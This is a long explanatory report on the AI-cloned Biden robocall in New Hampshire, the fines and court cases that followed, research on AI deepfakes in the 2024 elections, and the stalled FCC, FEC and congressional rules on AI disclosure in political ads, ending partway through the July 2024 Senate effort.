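# After the New Hampshire Biden robocall: election deepfake laws and AI disclosure in political ads

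## What was the New Hampshire robocall, and was it typical of AI in the 2024 election?

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats in the state got a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice urged them to save their vote for November. Biden had not recorded the message. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid for an AI imitation of Biden's voice. The call was a robocall, an automated call that plays a recorded or artificial voice to many numbers. It was also a deepfake, which is audio, video or an image, usually made with AI, that falsely shows a real person saying or doing something. The call became the standard American example of AI interfering with an election, and politicians cited it in arguing for new state laws, bills in Congress and a federal rule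 on AI in broadcast political ads.

### The call and the man behind it

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, investigated the scheme, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the fullest account. At 8:57 on the Saturday morning, Kramer emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician experienced with AI tools. By 10:13 Carpenter had sent back two versions in Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs software. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

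The message accused Republicans of pushing Democrats and independents to vote in the Republican primary. It included a Biden catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey," which Kramer had added to get people's attention. It then said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." The FCC took this as falsely implying that people couldn't vote in both the primary and the November election.

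Kramer also spoofed the caller ID, making the calls display the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. He found her number in a filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. Sullivan was treasurer of a group asking Democrats to write Biden's name on their ballots. Biden had stayed off the ballot because the national party had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar and the state was voting early anyway. He won as a write-in candidate.

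Sources disagree on how many calls were placed. Kramer asked his vendor, Voice Broadcasting, for about 25,000 and later told investigators he had sent 5,000. Life Corporation, whose equipment the vendor used, reported 9,581, and the FCC adopted that figure. It is the only figure here that comes from call records, and it is a count of calls placed, not people who listened. At the April 2024 hearing printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), New Hampshire Secretary of State David Scanlan gave the state attorney general's estimate as 5,000 to 25,000, a range that matches Kramer's two numbers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy put it at "up to 25,000" voters, and Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* at up to 20,000.

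Sullivan's phone started ringing while the calls were still going out, and on Monday she complained to the state. The same day, the attorney general's office announced in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024) that the message appeared to be artificial. Finding the culprit took longer. Kramer texted Carpenter a news story with the comment "shhhhhhh" and, by Carpenter's account, assured him that nobody could trace the call. Carpenter told his story to NBC News on 23 February, and three days later Kramer admitted he was behind the calls.

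Kramer has said ever since that he meant to warn the country about AI in campaigns and prompt regulation. He later testified that it was a New Year's resolution: "This is going to be my one good deed this year" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The month of silence and Carpenter's statement that Kramer asked him to delete their emails cast doubt on this explanation. Kramer had also done paid work for Dean Phillips, a congressman who was running against Biden in the primary. The Phillips campaign denied any part in the calls, and Kramer also said it was not involved.

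### What the law did about it

Officials and voters had to use existing federal and state laws on telephones, caller ID and voter intimidation against the call. None of these laws was written with deepfakes in mind, and the results were mixed. New Hampshire didn't pass a deepfake law until later in 2024.

The quickest response came from the FCC, which ruled unanimously on 8 February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That law forbids calls to home lines in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand or an exemption applies. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, valued the ruling because it let state attorneys general pursue people who make such calls. It added little in this case because Kramer's message was a recording, so the law's ban on "prerecorded" voices already covered it.

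The FCC did not use that Act against Kramer. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) noted that neither he nor the phone company was charged under it, and according to Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024), the fines were for the false caller ID, not the AI voice. The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which makes it illegal to knowingly transmit misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The content of the call is not an element of the offence, though the FCC did treat the cloned voice as evidence of intent. The 2009 Act would not have applied if Kramer had sent the same fake Biden message from his own number.

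The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It started from $1,000 a call, doubled that because the conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious, and multiplied by the 3,000 calls its staff had individually verified. Kramer never answered the charge. One commissioner, Nathan Simington, dissented. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the phone network, had faced a proposed fine of $2 million. It settled in August 2024, agreeing to pay $1 million and check its customers more strictly. Lingo had earlier told reporters that it had no part in producing the calls and had complied with the rules, according to Fortune (2024).

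As of December 2025, Kramer was still refusing to pay the $6 million fine, and there has been no sign since then of a payment or of a lawsuit to collect it. The FCC cannot collect the fine itself. In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to uphold the agency's power to assess fines, reasoning that nobody has to pay such a fine until the Justice Department has sued and won. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the court in such a suit considers the case afresh and owes the FCC's findings no deference.

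In June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted Kramer of all 11 felony counts of voter suppression and all 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. He could have gone to prison for decades. He did not deny making the calls. He argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, held in defiance of the national party, was a meaningless straw poll, though the party's convention eventually seated the state's delegates. He also told the jurors he had meant the calls as a good deed. Juries don't give reasons, so it is hard to know whether the legal argument or his account of his motive persuaded them.

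In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer and the companies in federal court. They relied on the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, and two state laws that require political calls to identify who is behind them. The companies settled. According to the League, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation conceded that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

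Kramer never appeared, so he lost by default. A magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) found him liable on all four counts, and the district judge adopted it that November. Each voter was due $500 under the federal phone law and $2,000 under the state laws, for a total of $2,500, which the court tripled to $7,500 because he had acted knowingly. His acquittal did not block the civil claims, which arose under different statutes and required a lower standard of proof. The judge also barred Kramer from running a similar scheme again.

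The League's legal director called the decision a "critical precedent", but that seems overstated. In a default judgment, the court accepts the plaintiffs' factual claims as true because nobody contests them. This court also expressly assumed, without deciding, that private citizens may sue under that part of the Voting Rights Act. Kramer says he will not pay the $22,500 either.

### How it became the example

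The call had features that most election deepfakes lack. It used the voice of a sitting president, which everyone knew and the White House could disown within a day. The request to stay away from the polls was much harder to defend as satire or rough campaigning than a doctored clip of an opponent. A culprit who paid a magician $150 for the recording also makes a better and more worrying story than an anonymous account.

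Timing also helped the AI robocall get attention. In his written *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* (2024), Scanlan wrote that his state might be the first to have faced the technology in an election. He told the senators that the primary had been running smoothly and the national press was in town looking for something to report. CyberScoop published *New Hampshire robocall kicks off era of AI-enabled election disinformation* (2024) that January, when the year's campaigning had barely begun.

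Officials cited the robocall as a warning. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called it "a chilling example" before playing the recording at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 April 2024. If a street magician could cause this much trouble, he said, "imagine what Vladimir Putin or China can do". In September, in a statement attached to the fine, Rosenworcel wrote that it was "now cheap and easy to use Artificial Intelligence to clone voices", and used the case to argue for the FCC's proposed disclosure rule for political ads. Kramer defended himself in similar terms, telling a podcast that February that without him "these regulations would have never changed".

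### Did it keep anyone at home?

No evidence shows that the call kept voters home. Scanlan told the senators that turnout set a record for a Republican primary and for a Democratic primary with an incumbent president running, and that the call "did not seem to have an impact". When Blumenthal pressed him, he agreed that nobody could truly know. That is about right, because the call could have kept a few hundred of its recipients home even with record statewide turnout. To find out, someone would have to compare the voters on Kramer's list with similar voters who were not on it.

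The legal cases did not have to settle whether the call affected voters. The FCC needed to show only that Kramer intended to deceive, and the Voting Rights Act covers attempts. In the civil case, three recipients who sued had all realised that the caller was not Biden, and all three voted, but they are not a random sample of the people who received the call.

### The rest of 2024

Whether the call deserved its prominence depends partly on how else AI was used in elections that year. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analyzed every case in *WIRED*'s database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. They sorted the cases by whether anyone meant to deceive and estimated what each deceptive one would have cost to make without AI.

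Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. Some were parodies, some were factual errors by chatbots, and in many, campaigns openly used AI to improve their material. For the other 39, the same result without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content.

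They argue that because the robocall played a fixed recording, a voice impersonator could have made it about as easily, and that the rules against such calls were years old. Scanlan had also said in his testimony that an impressionist could have done it, but he was bothered that someone with so little experience could. The timestamps tend to support his concern. At $150, AI may not have saved Kramer any money, but it gave him a usable imitation of Biden's voice in about an hour and a quarter on a Saturday morning.

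Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database includes only cases somebody noticed, and another tracker, which began a few months earlier, listed 133. Even so, both counts are small for a year in which so much of the world voted.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, came to a similar view using a different method. Its security centre followed elections as they happened and counted AI fakes that had demonstrably gone viral. A May 2024 report found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. Carter reported in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* that the centre confirmed 16 viral cases in that summer's British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections.

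The American campaign had more of it, though the researchers still called the level moderate. They also traced how three of the best-known US deepfakes spread. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary of the research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that people did most of the spreading. Circulation of a parody video of Kamala Harris peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Of the ten most influential accounts that shared a fake image of a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt on Donald Trump's life, four belonged to news outlets and a fact-checker that were debunking it.

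*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell's January 2025 summary of the year for a parliamentary committee, reported no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result. Stockwell's reasons were that there was little such material compared with ordinary false claims by politicians and influencers, and that most people who consumed it already agreed with it. This is weaker than a finding of no effect, because tracking shares can show how far a video travelled but not what its viewers would otherwise have done, and a phone call produces no shares to track.

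The robocall was an unusual use of AI in the election. The most common AI fake in the American campaign was a smear that appeared to show a candidate or other figure saying or doing something disgraceful, and it circulated on social media among people who disliked the target. Kramer's call went privately to a list of Biden's likely supporters and tried to stop them from voting. It was typical in that it was cheap, it could have been done without AI, and nobody has measured an effect.

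All of this evidence comes from the tools and habits of 2024. In November 2025, Stockwell identified attempts to reduce turnout as one of the new misuses of AI in that year's elections (*From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, 2025). He had already warned the parliamentary committee about fake calls that keep voters at home, and he thought AI falsehoods posed a greater risk in local contests, where voters are less decided and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

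## Why did neither the FCC nor the FEC adopt a rule on AI in political ads?

The FCC and the FEC both considered new rules on AI in political ads in 2024, but neither adopted any. At the FCC, three Democrats outvoted two Republicans to propose a rule, which would not be binding until the agency adopted a final version. It had not done so when Donald Trump won the election, and Trump then made Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who had voted against the proposal, the FCC's chairman. The FEC decided that existing law covered fraud committed with AI. Since May 2025, it has had too few commissioners to make a rule.

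### What the FCC proposed

Jessica Rosenworcel announced the plan on 22 May 2024, four months after the robocall. The commissioners adopted it in July. CommLawCenter's *FCC Attempts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Political Advertising* described the vote as 3–2 along party lines. The Federal Register (2024) published the official text on 5 August.

The plan would have required only disclosure, and stations would have been responsible for it. When a station agreed to sell time for a political ad, it would have had to tell the buyer about the rule and ask whether the ad contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said no, the station would have had nothing more to do. If the buyer said yes, the station would have had to air a notice just before or during the ad and put a notice in its political file, the public record of political ad purchases that broadcasters and some other carriers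 must keep.

On radio, a voice would have said: "The following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." Television stations could have used speech or text. The text would have had to stay on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4% of the picture's height.

The FCC's proposed definition of AI-generated content covered any image, audio or video made with "computational technology" or another machine-based system that depicted a person's appearance, speech or behavior, or an event or situation. It specifically included AI voices that sound human and AI actors that look human, and it applied whether or not the content was deceptive. For example, the FCC described a candidate using AI to deliver her own speech in Spanish as a good use, but she would have needed the same notice as a candidate who faked an opponent's confession.

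The FCC's proposed rule would have covered radio and television stations, cable and satellite companies when they air television or radio programming they control, and US studios that send programs to foreign stations for broadcast back into the country. It would have applied to ads about issues as well as candidates, and to state as well as federal races. It would not have covered streaming services or social media, where the FCC did not claim the power to impose it.

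Rosenworcel used the robocall to argue for the plan. Radio World's *FCC Proposal to Regulate AI-Generated Political Ads Moves Forward* reported her July statement, which recalled that an AI imitation of Biden had told thousands of New Hampshire voters "not to vote". Radio Ink's *Rosenworcel Counters FEC AI ‘Chaos’ Claim With Call For Unity* reported that she had also cited the robocall when answering the plan's critics at a public forum.

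The FCC's proposed rule would not have applied to the robocall. It covered ads on broadcast, cable and satellite services, and Steve Kramer made phone calls. Even if he had bought radio time for the same recording, the station would only have had to ask him whether he had used AI, and he could have lied. The robocall showed that voice cloning had become cheap and easy, which is a reason to worry about political ads in general. But it was a poor example of what this rule would have addressed, because the rule would have worked only for campaigns and advocacy groups willing to answer a station's question honestly.

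### Which agency had the power?

The FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, made the first serious challenge before the FCC had released its draft. In a letter of 3 June, published by the FEC (2024), he told Rosenworcel that parts of her plan would fall within his agency's exclusive jurisdiction. He relied on the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA), the campaign finance law the FEC administers, which includes rules on the disclaimers political ads must carry.

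Cooksey's main precedent was *Galliano v. United States Postal Service*, a 1988 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. The Postal Service had tried to impose its own disclaimer requirements on people who mailed requests for political contributions. The court ruled that it could not, and called the FEC "the exclusive administrative arbiter" of such questions. Cooksey reasoned that the FCC likewise could not add to the FEC's disclaimer requirements for television ads.

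Cooksey also disputed the FCC's claim to its own authority. The FCC's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Unveils First Step in New AI Transparency Effort* (2024), the press release announcing the plan, had cited the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act, a 2002 overhaul of campaign finance law. Cooksey replied that only one provision, section 201(b), related to the FCC. That section required the FCC to compile information that the FEC might need about certain broadcast ads, but did not give the FCC power to make anyone air a notice.

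Three days later the FEC's Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, wrote to Rosenworcel to support the plan. In *Weintraub Letter to Chairwoman Rosenworcel June 6 2024*, Weintraub (2024) argued that no single agency could deal with every aspect of AI in elections, so each should make rules within its own area. She pointed out that the 2002 act had specifically authorised the FCC to regulate some disclaimers on some political ads. She cited section 315(b)(2) of the Communications Act, which makes a federal candidate's right to discounted airtime depend on including a spoken or written statement in ads that mention an opponent.

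Weintraub was right about this, and Cooksey was wrong that there was only one relevant provision. The modern political file requirement, in section 315(e), also dates from 2002. *Galliano* is an imperfect comparison because Congress has written laws specifically about political broadcasting and put the FCC in charge of them. FECA governs federal elections, so the FEC's exclusive authority was no reason to stop the FCC from requiring a notice on an ad for governor.

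The FCC made a similar point, saying that the FEC did not oversee television and radio stations and had no power over state and local races or independent issue campaigns. Rosenworcel presented the rule as a small addition to stations' existing duties. They already had to publish who paid for a political ad, how much it cost and when it ran, so they could add whether it used AI. Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles elections, told the FCC that the two agencies' powers were complementary.

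The FCC had some power over political ads, but it is harder to say whether it had enough to adopt a rule on AI. Its July proposal relied mainly on the Communications Act of 1934. Section 303(r) lets the FCC make rules that the public interest requires, section 315 governs political ads, and section 317 requires stations to identify who paid for what they air, but none of these sections mentions AI. The FCC had used 303(r) before to stop stations from misleading listeners about contests, which is some precedent for a rule against deception on air.

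In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, his dissent from the July vote, Carr (2024) argued that these laws were too narrow to support the FCC's position. He said Congress had told the agency exactly what to do about political ads, which was to ensure equal access, keep records and identify sponsors. In his view, the FCC could not use a general power to add something that Congress had left out. He added that the courts would not defer to the FCC's reading of the law, because the Supreme Court had just ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*.

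Carr probably had the stronger argument, at least for part of the rule. The FCC conceded that section 303(r) did not apply to cable operators. It also noted that section 315 imposes programming duties only for candidate ads, and asked the public whether, given that limit, it could require notices on issue ads at all. That request may suggest the FCC doubted its authority, though agencies routinely invite comment on their legal basis. No court ruled on the question because the FCC never finished the rule.

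### The other objections

Carr also thought the rule would work badly because its definition was too broad. He argued that almost every modern ad uses "computational technology" to depict an event or situation, so the definition could cover computer graphics, cropped photos or a cleaned-up voice recording. He expected lawyers to tell campaigns to label everything, and viewers would then be unable to tell from the label which part of an ad was fake. The FCC called its definition "straightforward and simple to apply", but Carr was right about how broad it was when read literally. A narrower definition, limited to realistic fakes of real people, would have answered much of his objection.

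Carr was less convincing on censorship. The Communications Act bars stations from censoring candidates' ads, and he asked how the FCC could hold a station liable for running an ad without a notice when the station had no right to refuse the ad. But under the proposal, the station would have added the notice itself and run the ad unchanged. The difficulty would have come when a buyer refused to answer or a "credible third party" told the station the answer was false, and the FCC had not decided what stations should do in either case. Carr predicted that these third parties would be political operatives trying to get warnings put on their opponents' ads.

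The FCC's proposal also left out online ads, so the same ad could have carried a notice on broadcast television and none on a streaming service. Carr worried that people would take the missing notice as a sign that the online version was real. Four Republican senators, John Thune, Mitch McConnell, Eric Schmitt and Ted Cruz, made the same complaint in a letter that Thune's office published in *Thune, McConnell, Schmitt, Cruz Pan FCC Proposal to Regulate Political Speech* (2024). They added that local stations had no means of checking an ad for AI, and that the rule would burden stations but not their big technology competitors. Under the text the FCC released in July, however, stations could rely on what the buyer told them, so the objection about checking doesn't quite fit.

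The senators also accused the FCC of acting as "a de facto arm of the Biden campaign". The Democratic National Committee had endorsed a request for the FEC to regulate AI in campaign ads, and Carr cited press reports that Democrats feared falling behind Republicans in using the technology. The timing added to such suspicions, because Rosenworcel reportedly hoped to have the rule in place before the November election. Carr pointed out that public comment would still be open in September, when early voting began in some states. In response to a similar complaint from the FEC, an FCC spokesperson said that Cooksey had announced the FEC's own plans to act on AI ads that year, and that it wasn't clear why only the FCC's rule would cause chaos (Communications Daily, 2024).

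The National Association of Broadcasters asked the FCC to close the proceeding and leave the matter to Congress, according to TV Technology's *NAB Tells FCC Its Plan for Political AI Disclosure Can’t Stand*. Cornrevere, Terr and Coleman (2024), writing for the free speech group FIRE, argued that the FCC was exceeding its authority in a "regulatory land rush". Public Knowledge, which campaigns on communications policy, supported the rule as a modest update to existing disclosure duties.

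Some Republicans tried to stop the FCC by legislation. Senator Mike Lee introduced the Ending FCC Meddling in Our Elections Act, and Representative Andrew Clyde led a House version that October, which would have barred the rule and anything "substantially similar". Law360's *GOP Senate Bill To Bar FCC's AI Disclosure Rule Blocked* reported that the Senate effort failed. By then, a rule already looked unlikely before the election. Neenan (2024), in *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*, reported on 7 October that Carr did not expect one in time, and the period for replying to others' comments ran until 11 October.

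### The FCC agreed about phone calls

Although the FCC's commissioners split over AI in political ads, all five supported a separate proposed rule on AI-generated phone calls on 7 August 2024, less than a month after the ad vote. Besozzi and Dull explained in *FCC Moves Forward with Proposed Rules for Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the rule would have required callers using an AI voice to disclose it at the start of the call, along with information identifying who was calling.

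Legal authority probably explains much of the difference. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act expressly covers calls with artificial voices, and FCC commissioners had already agreed in February that cloned voices counted. Regulating these calls was therefore hard to criticize as taking over the FEC's job.

Unlike the ad rule, this one would have covered the New Hampshire call, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Kramer. He had already ignored the existing rule on consent and displayed someone else's number, so he was unlikely to begin the call by announcing that the voice was fake. At most, the FCC would have had another violation to charge him with.

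### What the FEC did instead

The FEC had started earlier, after the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned it on 13 July 2023, six months before the robocall. The petition asked for a regulation confirming that FECA's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied to deliberately deceptive AI content. In certain circumstances, that ban makes it illegal to falsely claim to speak or raise money for a candidate or party. The FEC asked for comments that August and received more than 2,000, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024).

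On 19 September 2024, the FEC voted not to start writing a regulation on AI in political ads. Instead, it issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads existing law and creates no new duty. *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) describes the existing ban on such misrepresentation as "technology neutral", meaning it applies whether people use AI, a forged signature or an ordinary lie. The FEC would consider each case individually.

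The FEC's interpretive rule was a compromise between the parties. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), both Democrats, credited their work with Republicans Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor and called the result "a small piece of the puzzle". The FEC needs four votes to act, and no party can hold more than three of its six seats, so it could not have passed a rule on party lines as the FCC did.

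Public Citizen got less than it had asked for. The FEC confirmed that using AI is no defence to fraudulent misrepresentation, which few people would have doubted, but did not settle whether a deepfake of an opponent is fraudulent misrepresentation. If a campaign airs a fake clip of its opponent and correctly states that it paid for the ad, viewers may be deceived about what the opponent said but not about who is running the ad. The ban, however, is about falsely claiming to act for someone else.

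### Would the ban have covered Kramer?

Kramer seems to fall outside both parts of the ban, 52 U.S.C. 30124, although the robocall looks like a better fit for it because the caller pretended to be Biden.

Subsection (a) applies only to federal candidates and their employees or agents. They may not fraudulently claim to speak, write or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Telling Biden's supporters to stay away from a primary in which he needed write-in votes could well count as damaging. But Kramer said he acted for no candidate, and if that is true, subsection (a) did not apply to him.

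He had earlier done paid work for Dean Phillips, so the FEC could have investigated whether he was still Phillips' agent in January 2024. It might also have had to show that he made the call in that role, which he and the campaign denied.

Subsection (b) applies to anyone, including a consultant acting alone, but only when the person pretends to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money. Kramer's message didn't ask for donations.

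So someone with no ties to a campaign can imitate a presidential candidate's voice to keep voters at home without breaking this law, though other laws may apply. The full regulation Public Citizen wanted would not have changed that, because the FEC can interpret the statute but only Congress can extend it to people it leaves out. Members of both houses have introduced bills to amend FECA. Lindenbaum and Broussard hoped that Congress would act but doubted that a "rogue actor bent on influencing an election" would obey a disclaimer rule.

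### Where things stood in late 2026

The FCC has not issued a final rule in its proceeding on political ads, docket 24-211. Lawyers writing for the Broadcast Law Blog concluded in 2026 that the FCC, FEC and congressional efforts of the Biden years "did not lead to national rules". In June 2026, the law firm Wiley advised campaigns in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* that federal law did not yet regulate deepfakes in political ads. Carr looks unlikely to revive the FCC's effort. At a debate shortly before the 2024 election, he said that Congress should decide whether to regulate political speech, according to Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads*. He has since taken up a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

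Campaigns have meanwhile used AI in their ads. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that observers had identified more than 200 AI-made ads in the midterm campaign.

The FCC was considering looser rules for phone calls. In October 2026 it sought comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, for a waiver that would let political organisations call cellphones with artificial or prerecorded voices without prior consent. The group said this would help campaigns reach people in more languages and make polls more accurate (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned of "a huge opportunity for abuse" so close to an election. Laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, but the waiver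 would exempt political calls to cellphones from the consent requirement that gave the FCC's February 2024 ruling on cloned voices its force.

After April 2025, the FEC had too few members to return to the subject. Trump fired Weintraub early that year, and two Republican commissioners resigned. The second, Dickerson, left on 30 April, which put the FEC below the four members it needs for a quorum, according to the LobbyComply Blog (2026). Trainor's departure that October left only Lindenbaum and Broussard. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reported that the FEC could not write rules, issue fines or hold public meetings without a quorum. The FEC therefore could not approve enforcement under its own interpretive rule during the 2026 midterms.

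Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. The Senate was due to vote on them on 7 December, and Greenwood expected them to be confirmed (*FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, 2026). They would join a commission with more than 300 unresolved enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties. With two members from each party and four votes needed for any decision, all four members would have to support a new rule on AI.

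## Why has Congress passed no law on election deepfakes?

Members of Congress have tried since 2023 to ban election deepfakes or require notices on political ads made with AI, but none of their bills has become law. The main attempt failed on 31 July 2024, when Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked the Senate to pass two bills without a recorded vote and Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, objected. Fischer and other Republicans thought the bills would restrict legitimate political speech. Republicans have controlled both houses since January 2025, and the bills' successors have made little progress.

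### How senators used the robocall

Klobuchar had introduced her proposed ban on 12 September 2023, four months before Kramer's call gave her a better example to cite. On 30 January 2024 she and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, wrote to the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that helps states run elections. Akin's *Senators Call for Action Against AI-Generated Election Disinformation* (2024) reported that they cited the robocall, asked the agency to help local officials deal with AI disinformation, and pointed to Klobuchar's bill.

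Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, gave new legislation only partial support when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 April. He called the robocall an attempt at voter suppression in which AI "was only a tool to accomplish the goal". He said state officials were able to warn voters promptly because reporters were already following the story. He wanted a disclosure on any AI-generated message aimed at voters, quick prosecutions and better voter education. His written testimony did not ask Congress for a ban, and he wondered at what point a fake stops being protected parody and becomes "something more malicious and illegal".

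Klobuchar, who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, was less hesitant at its meeting on 15 May. She cited the robocall, as well as fake images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had circulated. She said nobody in either party wanted to see "these fake ads or robocalls", according to Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* (2024).

### The proposed ban

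The *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), S. 2770, would have amended FECA, the federal campaign finance law, to bar any person, political committee or other organisation from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made audio, images or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. A fake would have counted as deceptive if it seemed authentic and either made a reasonable person believe in speech or conduct that never happened or gave that person a "fundamentally different" impression from the unaltered original.

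The bill exempted satire and parody. News organisations could have shown a deepfake if they told their audience that it was false or of doubtful authenticity. The bill did not exempt labelled deepfakes, though a prominent label might have kept one from fooling a reasonable person.

A candidate could have sued for damages or for an order to stop distribution, but would have needed "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. The original bill also treated any violation as defamation in itself, but the committee removed that clause.

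This ban would have covered the robocall. Biden was a federal candidate even though his name was not on New Hampshire's ballot, and Kramer knew the voice was fake. Kramer could have argued that he wanted to warn the country, not influence the primary, and the high standard of proof might have helped him. But of the people affected, only Biden could have sued, so the three voters who won damages from Kramer would have had no claim under this bill. A court order would have come too late, because the calls went out in one evening and Kramer stayed hidden for a month.

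### The disclosure bill

Six weeks after the robocall, Klobuchar introduced the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024), S. 3875, with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. It would have required anyone who paid for a political communication to include a notice if generative AI had created or materially altered any of its images, audio or video. It covered communications that urged a vote for or against a candidate, asked for money, or mentioned a candidate from 120 days before a primary until the general election.

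An audio ad would have complied if a voice named whoever paid for it and said that they "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication". The bill exempted minor edits such as cropping and colour correction, but not satire. The FEC could have fined violators up to $50,000 per communication. Failing to answer the FEC's notice of a complaint in time would have counted as admitting the alleged facts.

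The robocall would have needed this notice. The bill covered telephone banks, which FECA defines as more than 500 similar calls within 30 days, and Kramer's vendor placed 9,581 calls. The bill also treated any use of a candidate's voice as a mention of that candidate.

But Kramer would have had to give his own name and disclose his use of AI in a message meant to pass as Biden's, and he would almost certainly have left that out. The FEC could then have fined him, and the rule on unanswered notices would have suited his case, since he never replied to the FCC. But if the FEC had counted all the calls as one communication, he could have owed at most $50,000, compared with the FCC's $6 million fine.

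### The guidance bill

The *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024), S. 3897, which Klobuchar introduced with Collins, would have imposed duties only on the Election Assistance Commission. The commission would have had 60 days to publish voluntary guidelines for state and local election offices, in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The guidelines would have covered the use of AI in running elections, cybersecurity, and how to respond to false information. The committee added a study of AI in the 2024 elections, due by 5 November 2025. The bill banned nothing and set no penalties, so it could not have applied to Kramer.

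### What Republicans objected to

The Rules Committee approved the ban and the disclosure bill by 9–2 each, and the guidance bill by 11–0. The first two had less support than the 9–2 votes suggest. No Republican on the committee voted for either, and MeriTalk reported that six Republicans were absent. Some of the absent Republicans, including Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz, voted no by proxy, which did not count towards the totals, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security of 2024* (2024). The Republicans who had co-sponsored the bills did not sit on the committee.

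Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, called both bills "over-inclusive". She argued that the ban would restrict unpaid political speech, which federal campaign finance law had not done in its 50-year history, as Feiner (2024) reported for The Verge. The ban did cover unpaid speech. It applied to any person who knowingly distributed a deceptive deepfake to influence an election, which could have included a voter who posted one online without being paid. The disclosure bill was narrower because the committee had amended it to cover only paid communications.

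In *McConnell Opening Remarks At Rules Committee Markup On A.I. In Political Speech*, McConnell (2024) objected that the "reasonable person" test was so vague that politicians could use it to take down speech they disliked. He said campaigns already challenged misleading ads under existing law and could do the same with deepfakes. He added that the notices on political ads had always told voters who was paying for or endorsing an ad, and had never been used to regulate its content.

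Fischer thought states should regulate their own elections, and that their laws might get a fraudulent ad removed faster than a federal process would. Klobuchar offered to work through her colleagues' specific concerns, and replied that her bills dealt with federal elections and would leave state rules alone. That claim was only partly true, because FECA overrides state law on federal elections, so a new section of it could have displaced state rules on deepfakes of candidates for Congress or president.

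### The attempt to pass them in July

On 31 July 2024, Klobuchar asked for unanimous consent to pass the ban and the disclosure bill. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but any senator can block it. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, spoke first and cited the Biden robocalls as evidence that AI was already misleading voters, according to the Congressional Record (2024).

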